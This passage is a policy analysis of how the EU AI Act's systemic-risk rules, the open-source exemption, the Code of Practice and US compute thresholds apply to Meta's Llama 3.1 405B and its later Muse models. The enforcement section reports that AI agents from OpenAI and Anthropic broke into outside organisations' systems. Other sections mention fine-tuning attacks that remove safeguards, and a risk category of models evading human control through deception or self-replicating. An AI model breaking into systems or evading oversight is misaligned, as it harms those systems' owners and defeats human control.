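| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| BFCL | Using software tools | 88.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
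| MGSM | Mathematics in several languages | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.6 |

In Meta's comparison across 16 benchmarks, the 405B model scored higher than GPT-4o on nine and lower on seven. It scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the 15 benchmarks for which Sonnet had scores, lower on six and the same on one. Many of these differences may be too small to mean much, but the results would have given little support to a provider trying to prove that its model fell short of the frontier.

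Meta could have pointed to the exceptions. The 405B model trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than eight points on GPQA, one of the harder tests in the set. Meta had not released the versions that handle images and speech, and its researchers had stopped short of saying that the model matched the state of the art. The Commission would be unlikely, though, to find that these points manifestly called the presumption into question, especially when Meta was advertising the model as frontier-level.

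An earlier notification would probably not have helped. Before training, Meta could have offered only forecasts, and the Commission would have compared them with the models of that time. In Meta's comparison, the finished 405B model beat the older GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 benchmarks and tied on another.

### Could Meta rebut it now?

By December 2026 the case for an exception is much stronger. Llama 3.1 405B is far behind the most advanced models, some of which pose dangers regulators were not dealing with in 2024. For instance, the open letter that Uuk summarises says the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

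In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve. It also asks whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", so if Meta notified the Commission in 2027, Llama 3.1 405B would be compared with the most advanced models of 2027. If it no longer matched them, it would lack high-impact capabilities and so couldn't present systemic risk as the Act defines it.

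Meta would still have to prove the gap, and the 2024 benchmarks are poorly suited to this. The 405B model scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so no later model can beat it by more than 3.2 points. Meta would need to compare its model with current ones on newer, harder tests.

The guidelines also contain a reply to Meta's argument. In paragraph 39, the Commission says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. On this view, Meta would need stronger evidence than the provider of a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, because Llama 3.1 405B is at nearly four times the threshold, or up to four and a half times on the cumulative count.

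This reply seems fairly weak if the capability gap is large. Under the same paragraph, the question is whether a model's compute indicates that it is among the most advanced models, and a total from 2024 becomes less indicative as developers train with more compute and use it more efficiently. The Commission also promises to consider benchmark scores. The law uses compute to approximate capabilities, so good measurements of capabilities should generally outweigh it.

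The wording of Article 52 may be a bigger obstacle for Meta. An exemption must be exceptional and based on the model's specific characteristics, but every model eventually falls behind newer ones. The Commission could argue that age is not a specific characteristic and that the proper remedy is to raise the threshold for everyone. Meta could answer that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The guidelines support Meta's position on this point, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

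Timing also gives Meta an advantage over providers of newer models. Article 52 ties these arguments to the notification, and its reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A provider that notified a frontier model in 2025 therefore has no explicit procedure for reopening the question once the model is out of date. Meta has until August 2027 to bring its 2024 model into compliance, so it could first notify the Commission when the model is already three years old.

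If the Commission accepted Meta's arguments, Meta would no longer have the Article 55 duties, only the basic duties of Article 53. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII if it found the model's impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The number of users is one of the criteria, but neither Meta nor the Commission can easily count the people who run copies of a downloaded model.

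## Why the open-source exemption does not cover the model

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, but Llama 3.1 405B doesn't qualify, for two independent reasons. The exemption excludes systemic-risk models, and Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to be one because of its training compute. Meta's licence also doesn't fit what the European Commission means by "free and open-source". Meta would therefore have the full set of duties, several of which seem to assume that a provider still controls its model after release.

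### What the exemption waives

Article 53(2) waives the duties to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office and information for companies that build the model into their products. Article 54(6) waives the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content, and cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

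The European Commission reasons in its guidelines that a provider who publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information has already made it fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the provider's duties on both remain. Anyone can inspect all 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model, but Meta's download page for the smallest, *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives the amount and cut-off date of the pre-training text without naming the individual sources.

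To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and this basic information, use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and not charge for any of it. Even if Meta qualified, the exemption would spare it relatively little work. Meta has already published much of the technical information, and its Irish subsidiary is the licensor for users in the European Economic Area, so finding an EU representative should be easy. The exemption would help a small developer with no European office more.

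### The systemic-risk exclusion

The last sentence of Article 53(2) removes the exemption for models with systemic risk. According to Recital 104, an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of such a model from its obligations. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, so it does not qualify for the exemption under any licence unless Meta rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

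The Commission could accept in 2027 that the 405B model no longer matches the most advanced models. The exclusion would then stop applying, and whether Meta still owed the documentation would depend on the licence.

### The Llama licence against the guidelines

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, but with conditions. The table compares the main ones with paragraphs 76 to 84 of the Commission's guidelines.

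| Licence term | Commission's position | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | User-scale thresholds disqualify a licence | Disqualifies |
| No use for weapons, malware or child exploitation | Specific, proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable | Probably allowed |
| No use for spam, defamation or passing off output as human work | Safety restrictions must address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Doubtful |
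| Redistributors must include the licence, keep the copyright notice and display "Built with Llama" | Attribution and comparable licence terms are acceptable | Probably allowed |
| Names of models built with Llama or its outputs must begin with "Llama" | Attribution is acceptable, but the guidelines don't discuss naming | Unclear |

The 700 million clause is the clearest problem. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release on 23 July 2024 has no rights under the licence unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion". A company that passed 700 million later doesn't need permission, so the clause affects only a few very large companies.

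On the Commission's reading, a licence doesn't qualify if it withholds any one of the four rights, and paragraph 83 of its guidelines gives extra licensing above a certain number of monthly users as an example of a disqualifying term. It therefore wouldn't help Meta to argue that practically everyone else has all the required rights. The guidelines aren't binding, but a court would probably reach the same result, because Article 53(2) itself requires a "free and open-source licence" and Meta calls this one a "custom commercial license" on its download page.

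The acceptable-use policy less clearly rules out the exemption. The Commission generally allows a licence to restrict use only to ensure attribution and distribution on comparable terms. The final guidelines also allow specific safety restrictions, which *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists as a change from the consultation draft. These restrictions must be proportionate, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular users.

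Meta's bans on developing weapons and malware probably meet that test. Its ban on operating "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" addresses a real danger but also covers low-risk uses, and its ban on all military applications is similarly broad. Meta may also be able to change the rules later, since the licence incorporates the policy by web address and Meta directs users there for the latest copy. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's requirement that a licence guarantee freedom from later restrictions.

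The naming rule is milder than the term it followed, a ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the licences line by line and shows that Meta deleted that ban, which would have plainly restricted use. Developers may now train other models on the outputs, but if they distribute the result, its name must begin with "Llama". This requirement resembles attribution for a modified copy of Llama, but it is harder to defend for a separate model that contains none of Meta's weights and learned from Llama's answers alongside much other data.

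Another condition ends the licence of anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. The guidelines don't mention such clauses. Established open-source licences contain narrower versions, usually limited to patents, so this clause alone seems unlikely to rule out the exemption.

### The same models under Apache 2.0

Llama 3.1 405B would not be exempt even if Meta had released it under Apache 2.0, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Apache 2.0 would solve only the licence problem. It is a widely used open-source licence that permits any use, including commercial use, as long as people who redistribute the work keep the notices and mark their changes.

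The 8B and 70B models, by contrast, are general-purpose models below the 10^25 threshold, so the exclusion doesn't apply unless the Commission designates one of them. They could be exempt if released under Apache 2.0, but they aren't under the Llama licence because its 700 million clause applies to the whole family. Meta calls them open source too, but on the Commission's reading it owes full documentation for both.

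Changing the licence might not be enough even for the smaller models. Meta's download page requires users to share their contact information, which Meta handles under its general privacy policy. The Commission accepts reasonable user verification for safety, but it treats compulsory collection of personal data like charging a price unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. Meta sets no such limit on the page, so it would probably have to remove the requirement or restrict how it uses the data.

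### Duties after the weights are public

Without the exemption, Meta has both the basic duties and those of Article 55. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the most detailed guide to the Article 55 duties. It is part of the Code of Practice, which Meta has declined to sign. The chapter contains specific provisions for downloadable models, and some of the duties fit open release much better than others.

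Recall is the requirement that fits an open model worst. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the chapter requires providers to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, and the Commission can request the same under the Act. Meta could take down its download pages and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it couldn't disable a copy on someone else's machine. The Act's definition of recall, which legislators wrote for AI systems rather than models, covers measures that aim to take a product out of service. A serious attempt might therefore satisfy the law even if many copies stayed in use.

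The chapter suggests adjusting the licence as one way to restrict a model. This would do little for Llama 3.1, because Meta could demand deletion mainly from people who had already broken its terms. Meta can end a user's licence for a breach, and the user must then delete the files. Otherwise, a licence ends only under the lawsuit clause. Users who follow the terms keep their rights and can pass copies to others under the same agreement.

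The chapter requires safety measures that are robust enough for the way the provider distributes the model. They should withstand, among other things, fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data remains fairly effective after release, since a user would have to teach the model the missing material. Training a model to refuse requests is less durable because users can retrain it. They can also leave out an external filter such as Llama Guard. Meta says it will publish improved versions, but it can't make anyone replace an old copy.

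The chapter also requires providers to test for this. Evaluators must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, fine-tune it where appropriate, and check whether its safeguards survive such attacks. Providers must also leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities later improve or people bypass its safeguards. For a downloadable model, that means they must judge whether the risks would be acceptable with most safeguards gone.

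The monitoring and incident-reporting duties are easier to meet than they first appear. Most of the methods the chapter suggests work without access to users' conversations. Providers can collect feedback, offer anonymous reporting channels, watch software repositories and known malware, and read police and media reports. Meta already gives addresses for reporting dangerous output and breaches of its policy. Reporting deadlines start only when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident, and range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A provider must analyse the cause, including the inputs someone used, but may record that it doesn't yet have the information.

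The chapter is less clear about when monitoring ends. It defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the model's retirement from "being made available on the market", but other people could still distribute Llama 3.1 405B for years after Meta stops offering it. If the definition refers only to Meta's own supply, the duty could end while people are still using the model. If it includes supply by others, Meta might never be able to end the duty.

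The chapter requires a provider to protect a model's weights from theft only until the provider publishes or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. One company's open release can therefore reduce the security that another company must provide for a weaker closed model. That makes sense if the open model is better at everything, but the chapter doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model might be weaker overall but better at designing biological weapons, so its weights would still be worth stealing.

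Providers must give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Open release makes this duty easier to meet, because publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide that access.

The chapter also has looser rules for older models. A provider can avoid some requirements, such as external evaluation, by showing that its model is similarly safe to a "safe reference model". A model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without going through the full risk assessment, if the provider knows it well enough and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Meta could propose Llama 3.1 405B on this basis. Outsiders have had public access to the model for more than two years and many chances to find serious problems, which is useful evidence, but a release date alone shows very little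 about safety.

### Are these duties unfair to open release?

The main complaint is that open developers have to anticipate problems before release and remain responsible for assessing a model they can no longer change. A company that keeps its weights can release a model cautiously, watch how people use it, and add filters or shut it down if something goes wrong. A strict regulator could therefore push developers towards closed models, even though EU legislators created the exemption partly because open models help research and economic growth.

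A large company like Meta can afford the external evaluators and risk-management team needed to meet these duties, while a university consortium or a small open-source developer may struggle. The chapter's chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The chapter allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, but they would still have to justify an irreversible release.

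Most of the work can happen before release. Providers who follow the chapter must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and must have their overall safety framework in place at least two weeks before release. EU legislators also required early notification, partly because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after an open-source release, according to Recital 112, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

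Providers can also release a model in stages. The chapter's examples of mitigation include limiting access to vetted users and withholding the weights at first. A developer could offer the model through its own servers, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights once the remaining risks look acceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly argues for tiered rules, under which more advanced models would have to meet stricter conditions before release.

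Meta's recent releases show what such a delay might look like, whatever the company's reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 without deciding whether to publish its weights, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. This is weak evidence that losing the exemption discourages openness, because if Muse Spark 1.3 is a systemic-risk model, Meta owes the same documentation whether or not it publishes the weights.

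On balance, the reply is convincing for new models. A provider can no longer correct a mistake after an open release, so it is reasonable to ask for more confidence beforehand. It would be unfair to punish a provider for failing to retrieve copies it cannot reach, but the Commission could avoid this by judging the provider on its assessment before release and on the steps it can still take afterwards.

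That solution comes too late for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta can still evaluate the model, document it and report incidents, but it can no longer use the evaluation results to decide who gets the weights.

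## When the EU duties apply to Meta and how it has responded

Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the EU threshold when Meta released it, but Meta has until 2 August 2027 to meet the resulting duties. The AI Act entered into force nine days after the release, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Article 111(3) gives providers two more years to comply for models that were already on the market. Meta has declined to sign the Code of Practice and has moved on to a new family of models, Muse, which does not qualify for the delay.

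### The deadline for older models

Under Article 111(3), a provider whose general-purpose model was already on the EU market when the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the provision from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which incorporates Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. That amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this deadline. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same date after the amendment.

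The rules for existing high-risk AI systems are more lenient. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already in use when its rules begin to apply mostly stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2030. Article 111(3) does not depend on design changes, so Meta will have duties for the 405B model in August 2027 even if it leaves the model unchanged.

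It is less clear whether the duties would still apply if Meta stopped offering the model before then. The provision covers models that "have been placed on the market", which will always be true of the 405B, and other people would still be using their copies. Meta could argue that documenting a product it no longer supplies makes little sense. The wording favours the Commission, but nobody has tested it.

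The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as work on the same model, so an older model keeps the later deadline throughout its lifecycle. Meta could therefore fine-tune the 405B again in early 2027 and still have until August to comply. A model from a new pre-training run would have to comply at once.

The guidelines also relax some of what providers of older models must do. They don't have to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, in three situations:

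- it is impossible to do this for something the provider did in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is unavailable;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such gap in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training content.

This relief covers only some of Meta's duties. Under the guidelines, the explanations go in the two documents about training data and copyright, and there is no similar relief from the Article 55 duties to evaluate the model and manage its risks. Meta may also struggle to argue that its records are missing. It assembled and filtered the 15.6 trillion tokens in 2023 and 2024, when legislators were already negotiating the Act, and it had far more staff for record-keeping than most developers.

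### Notification and the official list

There is no public sign that Meta has notified the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Neither is evidence of a breach by Meta, because providers submit notifications privately and the deadline for this model is still months away.

Meta might gain from notifying the European Commission early. Since 2 August 2025, the Commission has been able to accept or reject arguments against a classification. A provider that contests a new model's classification must carry out the Article 55 duties while it waits for a decision, but if Meta filed in early 2027, it might have a decision on the 405B before any duties begin. Filing early would also give the Commission more time to ask difficult questions, but a rejection would leave Meta no worse off legally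 than if it had not filed.

Training summaries are easier to check because providers have to publish them. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses "Llama 3.1-405B" as its example of a model name, but Meta does not seem to have filled in the template for that model. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 published summaries, none for a Llama model. The survey also lists 46 models whose providers should have published a summary but apparently haven't. No Llama model is on that list either, which fits the later deadline for Llama models.

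Microsoft has already published summaries for Phi-2 and Phi-3, small language models released before Llama 3.1, so early compliance is clearly possible for models of that age.

### What the July 2024 reports got wrong

Some coverage of the release suggested that the AI Act might keep Llama 3.1 out of Europe. Calviño (2024), in *The EU AI Act migth prevent Meta from implementing their AI models*, correctly noted that the model's 3.8×10^25 operations exceeded the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but treated that threshold as a technical limit on training and concluded that the EU would have to choose between enforcing the law and allowing developers to use more compute.

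The Act doesn't cap training compute. A provider can sell a model trained with 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP in the EU, as long as it carries out the extra duties. The closest the Act comes to a ban is the Commission's power, in effect since August 2026, to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled based on the model's risks or the provider's conduct. Meta offered Llama 3.1 in Europe, and the model's licence names an Irish subsidiary as the licensor for users there.

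The confusion is understandable because the week before the 405B release, Meta confirmed that it would withhold a different model from the EU, an upcoming multimodal Llama that handles images as well as text. Silicon UK reported that Meta gave the "unpredictable nature" of the EU's regulatory environment as its reason. The news site Axios, which broke the story, wrote that Meta was concerned about how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applied to training on Europeans' data, not about the AI Act.

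Meta's later releases support that account. In September 2024 it published multimodal versions as part of Llama 3.2, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Those models had 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, and Meta had built them on the 8B and 70B models, whose training compute, estimated from their design, is below the threshold. Meta therefore withheld the smaller models and released Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above the threshold, when it would have done the opposite if the threshold had driven its decisions.

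The later deadline in Article 111(3) applies only to models that were on the EU market before August 2025. If Meta now offered one of these withheld versions there for the first time, that version would have to comply immediately, whatever its age.

### Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign it. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and went far beyond the Act's requirements, and warned that it would hold back advanced AI in Europe. Most of Meta's competitors did sign. The website AGI Safeguards counted 28 signatories by early 2026, with Elon Musk's xAI signing only the safety chapter and no Chinese company signing.

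Meta has not changed its position since. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model, last updated in July 2026, Meta answers "No" when asked whether it is a signatory.

Kaplan's complaint about overreach has some basis. Article 55 states the duties for systemic-risk models broadly, and the Code turns them into detailed requirements, including deadlines measured in days for incident reports. But any useful code would have to add detail, and signing this one is voluntary. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker. A company that signs knows which measures the Commission will look for, whereas one that doesn't must interpret the Act itself and then persuade the Commission that its interpretation is right.

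Under paragraph 95 of the guidelines, a provider that does not adhere to the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the ones in the Code. A company that has rejected the Code may therefore still end up writing a detailed comparison with it. This lends some support to Meta's view that the Code works as more than a voluntary option, although the gap analysis is only an example of how to comply.

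Such a provider may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The Commission also expects to need more detail about changes to the model. For signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

Most of this is still in the future for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta could use the remaining months to write the gap analysis. This would be useful because several of the Code's measures for open models only make sense before release, so Meta would have to say which of them it took in 2024 and what it offers in place of the others.

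### The Commission's powers

For the first year of the model rules, the Commission could not enforce them. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and the guidelines group them by article:

- **Article 91:** request documents and information from a provider.
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model, with access from the provider.
- **Article 93:** request measures, from risk mitigation up to recalling the model.
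- **Article 101:** impose fines.

Some of these powers matter less for a downloadable model. The AI Office doesn't need Meta's permission to test Llama 3.1 405B, because it can download the weights like anyone else. It would need Meta to provide what it can't get from the weights, such as training records, internal test results and unreleased versions.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The reporting channel could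 be especially useful for open-weight models, because those companies can see how their copies behave and Meta can't.

Staffing may be the tighter constraint on the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office would probably put the newest and most dangerous models first, and a three-year-old Llama model is unlikely to be among them by 2027.

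The Commission also has little to enforce against the 405B until August 2027, when Meta's deadline to comply arrives. The guidelines say that from August 2026 the Commission will fine providers that are not fully compliant, but this is hard to read as overriding the later date in the Act itself.

### The largest possible fine

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so for Meta the ceiling is

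0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion.

The €15 million alternative is higher only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Act uses turnover from the financial year before the decision, so a fine over Llama 3.1 405B would be based on Meta's turnover for 2026 at the earliest.

This assumes that the Commission counts the whole group's turnover. Meta's training summary names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the provider of Muse Spark, so Meta could argue that only that subsidiary's turnover matters. EU competition law usually treats a subsidiary and its parent as a single business, and the Commission would probably try to do the same here.

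The actual fine for a first offence would almost certainly be much smaller, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Meta could not cite commitments under the Code in its defence. It could also be fined even if its model weren't dangerous, because refusing a request for information is itself an offence, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

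### Who received the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Two days later, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed to the news site Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she didn't name any (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Meta was one of five companies that didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

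The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, give external evaluators access, and monitor their models' use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), gives the same number and says the Commission declined to identify the companies. It describes the requests as a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

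In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

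Nobody has confirmed that Meta received a request, but it seems likely because more than 30 companies did and the Commission had warned non-signatories to expect more questions. Borak (2026) also lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models were involved in the hacking incidents. Any questions about compliance would mainly have concerned Meta's newer models, since the deadline for its Llama models had not passed.

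According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission asks again, and the company risks a fine only if it still fails to respond. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also raised stronger measures in September, saying that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", as reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

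### From Llama to Muse

The 2027 deadline applies to every Llama model that Meta offered in the EU before August 2025, including Llama 2 and the text-only models in the Llama 3 family. It does not apply to Llama 4, released in April 2025, because all Llama 4 models handle images and Meta's licence terms withheld them from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had placed the same restriction on the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2. The Muse models, released in 2026, are Meta's first major models to be subject to the EU rules without a delay.

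According to Meta's training summary, the company placed Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026. The duties already applied then, but the Commission could not enforce them for another four months. The summary also lists text, images, video and audio as training data for Muse Spark, which shows that Meta no longer keeps all its multimodal work out of Europe.

Meta has been less open with Muse than it was with Llama. The table shows what Meta had done with each model's weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) and an earlier report by Constantin.

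| Model | Timing | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Released April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Released by September 2026 | Publication planned as of September |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Released September 2026 | Undecided at release |
| Muse Glimmer, a distilled model with 30 billion parameters | Released by October 2026 | Open |
| Muse Wonder | Released October 2026 | Undecided at release |

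Meta's summary for Muse Spark reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training data in each of three categories (text, images and video, and audio), but gives no compute total or parameter count. If Meta trained on all 30 trillion tokens once, the short formula puts the model above 10^25 FLOP as long as it uses at least 56 billion parameters for each token. That would be a modest size for a flagship model, so Muse Spark is probably over the threshold. Muse Glimmer is probably under it, because a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The compute used to train the larger model it learned from doesn't count.

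Meta's decision about whether to release the weights of Muse Wonder can determine its duties under the Act, as Constantin writes, only if the model is outside the systemic-risk class. Meta's marketing makes it hard to argue that it is. The company says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, though it released the model without publishing benchmark results. Releasing the weights would matter for Muse Glimmer, which is probably small enough to qualify for the open-source exemption.

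The Muse summaries are the best available evidence of how Meta approaches the new rules, but they contain little detail. Providers are supposed to list the most relevant internet domains their crawlers visited, but for Muse Spark, Meta refers readers to a general page about its crawlers. It describes its large public datasets only as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. On a scale from A+ to F, AIAL gave all three of Meta's summaries a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Several of Anthropic's summaries received the same grades and OpenAI's did only slightly better, so Meta's lack of detail is fairly typical of large developers, including those that signed the Code.

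## The US 10^26 reporting trigger and the laws that reused it

Llama 3.1 405B has never exceeded a US compute threshold. Biden's executive order set the first one in October 2023 at 10^26 operations, 2.6 times the model's pre-training total. A federal export rule and three state laws later used the same number. Trump's administration has since removed both federal measures. The state laws remain, and one Meta model trained with more than 10^26 operations would bring the company under them.

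### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report on three subjects, and keep the reports up to date:

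- **Training:** current and planned training, and how the company protected it from physical and cyber threats.
- **Weights:** who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them.
- **Red-teaming:** the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests would apparently have had no results to report before then.

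These duties were much lighter than those in the EU's Article 55. A company didn't need permission to train or release a model, and the order set no level of risk at which the company had to stop. The order also didn't prohibit publishing weights, and left that question to a separate federal inquiry. A developer planning an open release could have answered all three sets of questions before the release, and afterwards would have reported that anyone might possess the weights.

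### The definition and the trigger

The order defined a dual-use foundation model by its design and abilities, without mentioning compute. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally learns without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

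Llama 3.1 405B clearly has the first four features, but the last is harder to judge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes trials in which access to the model did not significantly improve volunteers' performance at hacking or at planning chemical and biological attacks. But the definition also covers what a model could do after easy modification, and it disregards safeguards meant to stop users from reaching dangerous abilities. Both points make Llama 3.1 405B more likely to meet the definition, because anyone can download and retrain it.

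The compute trigger made it unnecessary to settle whether a model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under section 4.2(b), the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce defined other technical conditions. The department could therefore change the threshold without a new order. Unless it did, the developer of a model trained with less compute had nothing to report, even if the model met the definition.

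The order also set a lower trigger of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Llama 3.1 405B used 380 times that much compute, but the lower trigger didn't apply because the model's training data was mostly ordinary text and code. The order also used 10^26 in a planned reporting rule for US cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. The rule didn't apply to Meta's training of its own model.

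Meta therefore didn't have to report Llama 3.1 405B to the government under the model trigger. The order didn't specify whether to count fine-tuning or synthetic data, but even the generous estimate of 4.5×10^25 FLOP for all of Meta's work on the model is less than half of 10^26.

The gap comes from the training budget Meta chose. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have had to train the 405-billion-parameter model on about 41 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, or train a model of about 1.07 trillion parameters on the same amount of text. At the speed Meta measured on 16,384 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 177 days without interruptions, compared with 67 for the run it planned. Meta did not explain the size of the budget in its paper. Avoiding the report is an unlikely explanation, because a developer trying to stay just under the threshold could have trained a much larger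 model.

### The trigger for computing clusters

The order's second trigger applied to hardware, whatever its owner trained on it. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, a cluster counted if it met three tests:

- its machines were in a single data centre;
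- a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them;
- its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100 chips in a cluster of about 24,000. The chips were linked at 400 gigabits per second, so the network was easily fast enough. The cluster's speed depends on which peak rate one uses for the H100, and the order didn't specify a number format. At the standard 16-bit rate, the calculation is

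24,000 × 989×10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 2.4×10^19 FLOP/s,

or about a quarter of the trigger. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA also advertises rates "with sparsity", which double the figure again. They assume that two of every four weights are zero, so that the chip can skip half the multiplications.

| Peak rate | One H100 (FLOP/s) | 24,000 H100s (FLOP/s) | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
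| 16-bit | 0.99×10^15 | 2.4×10^19 | 24% |
| 8-bit | 1.98×10^15 | 4.7×10^19 | 47% |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96×10^15 | 9.5×10^19 | 95% |

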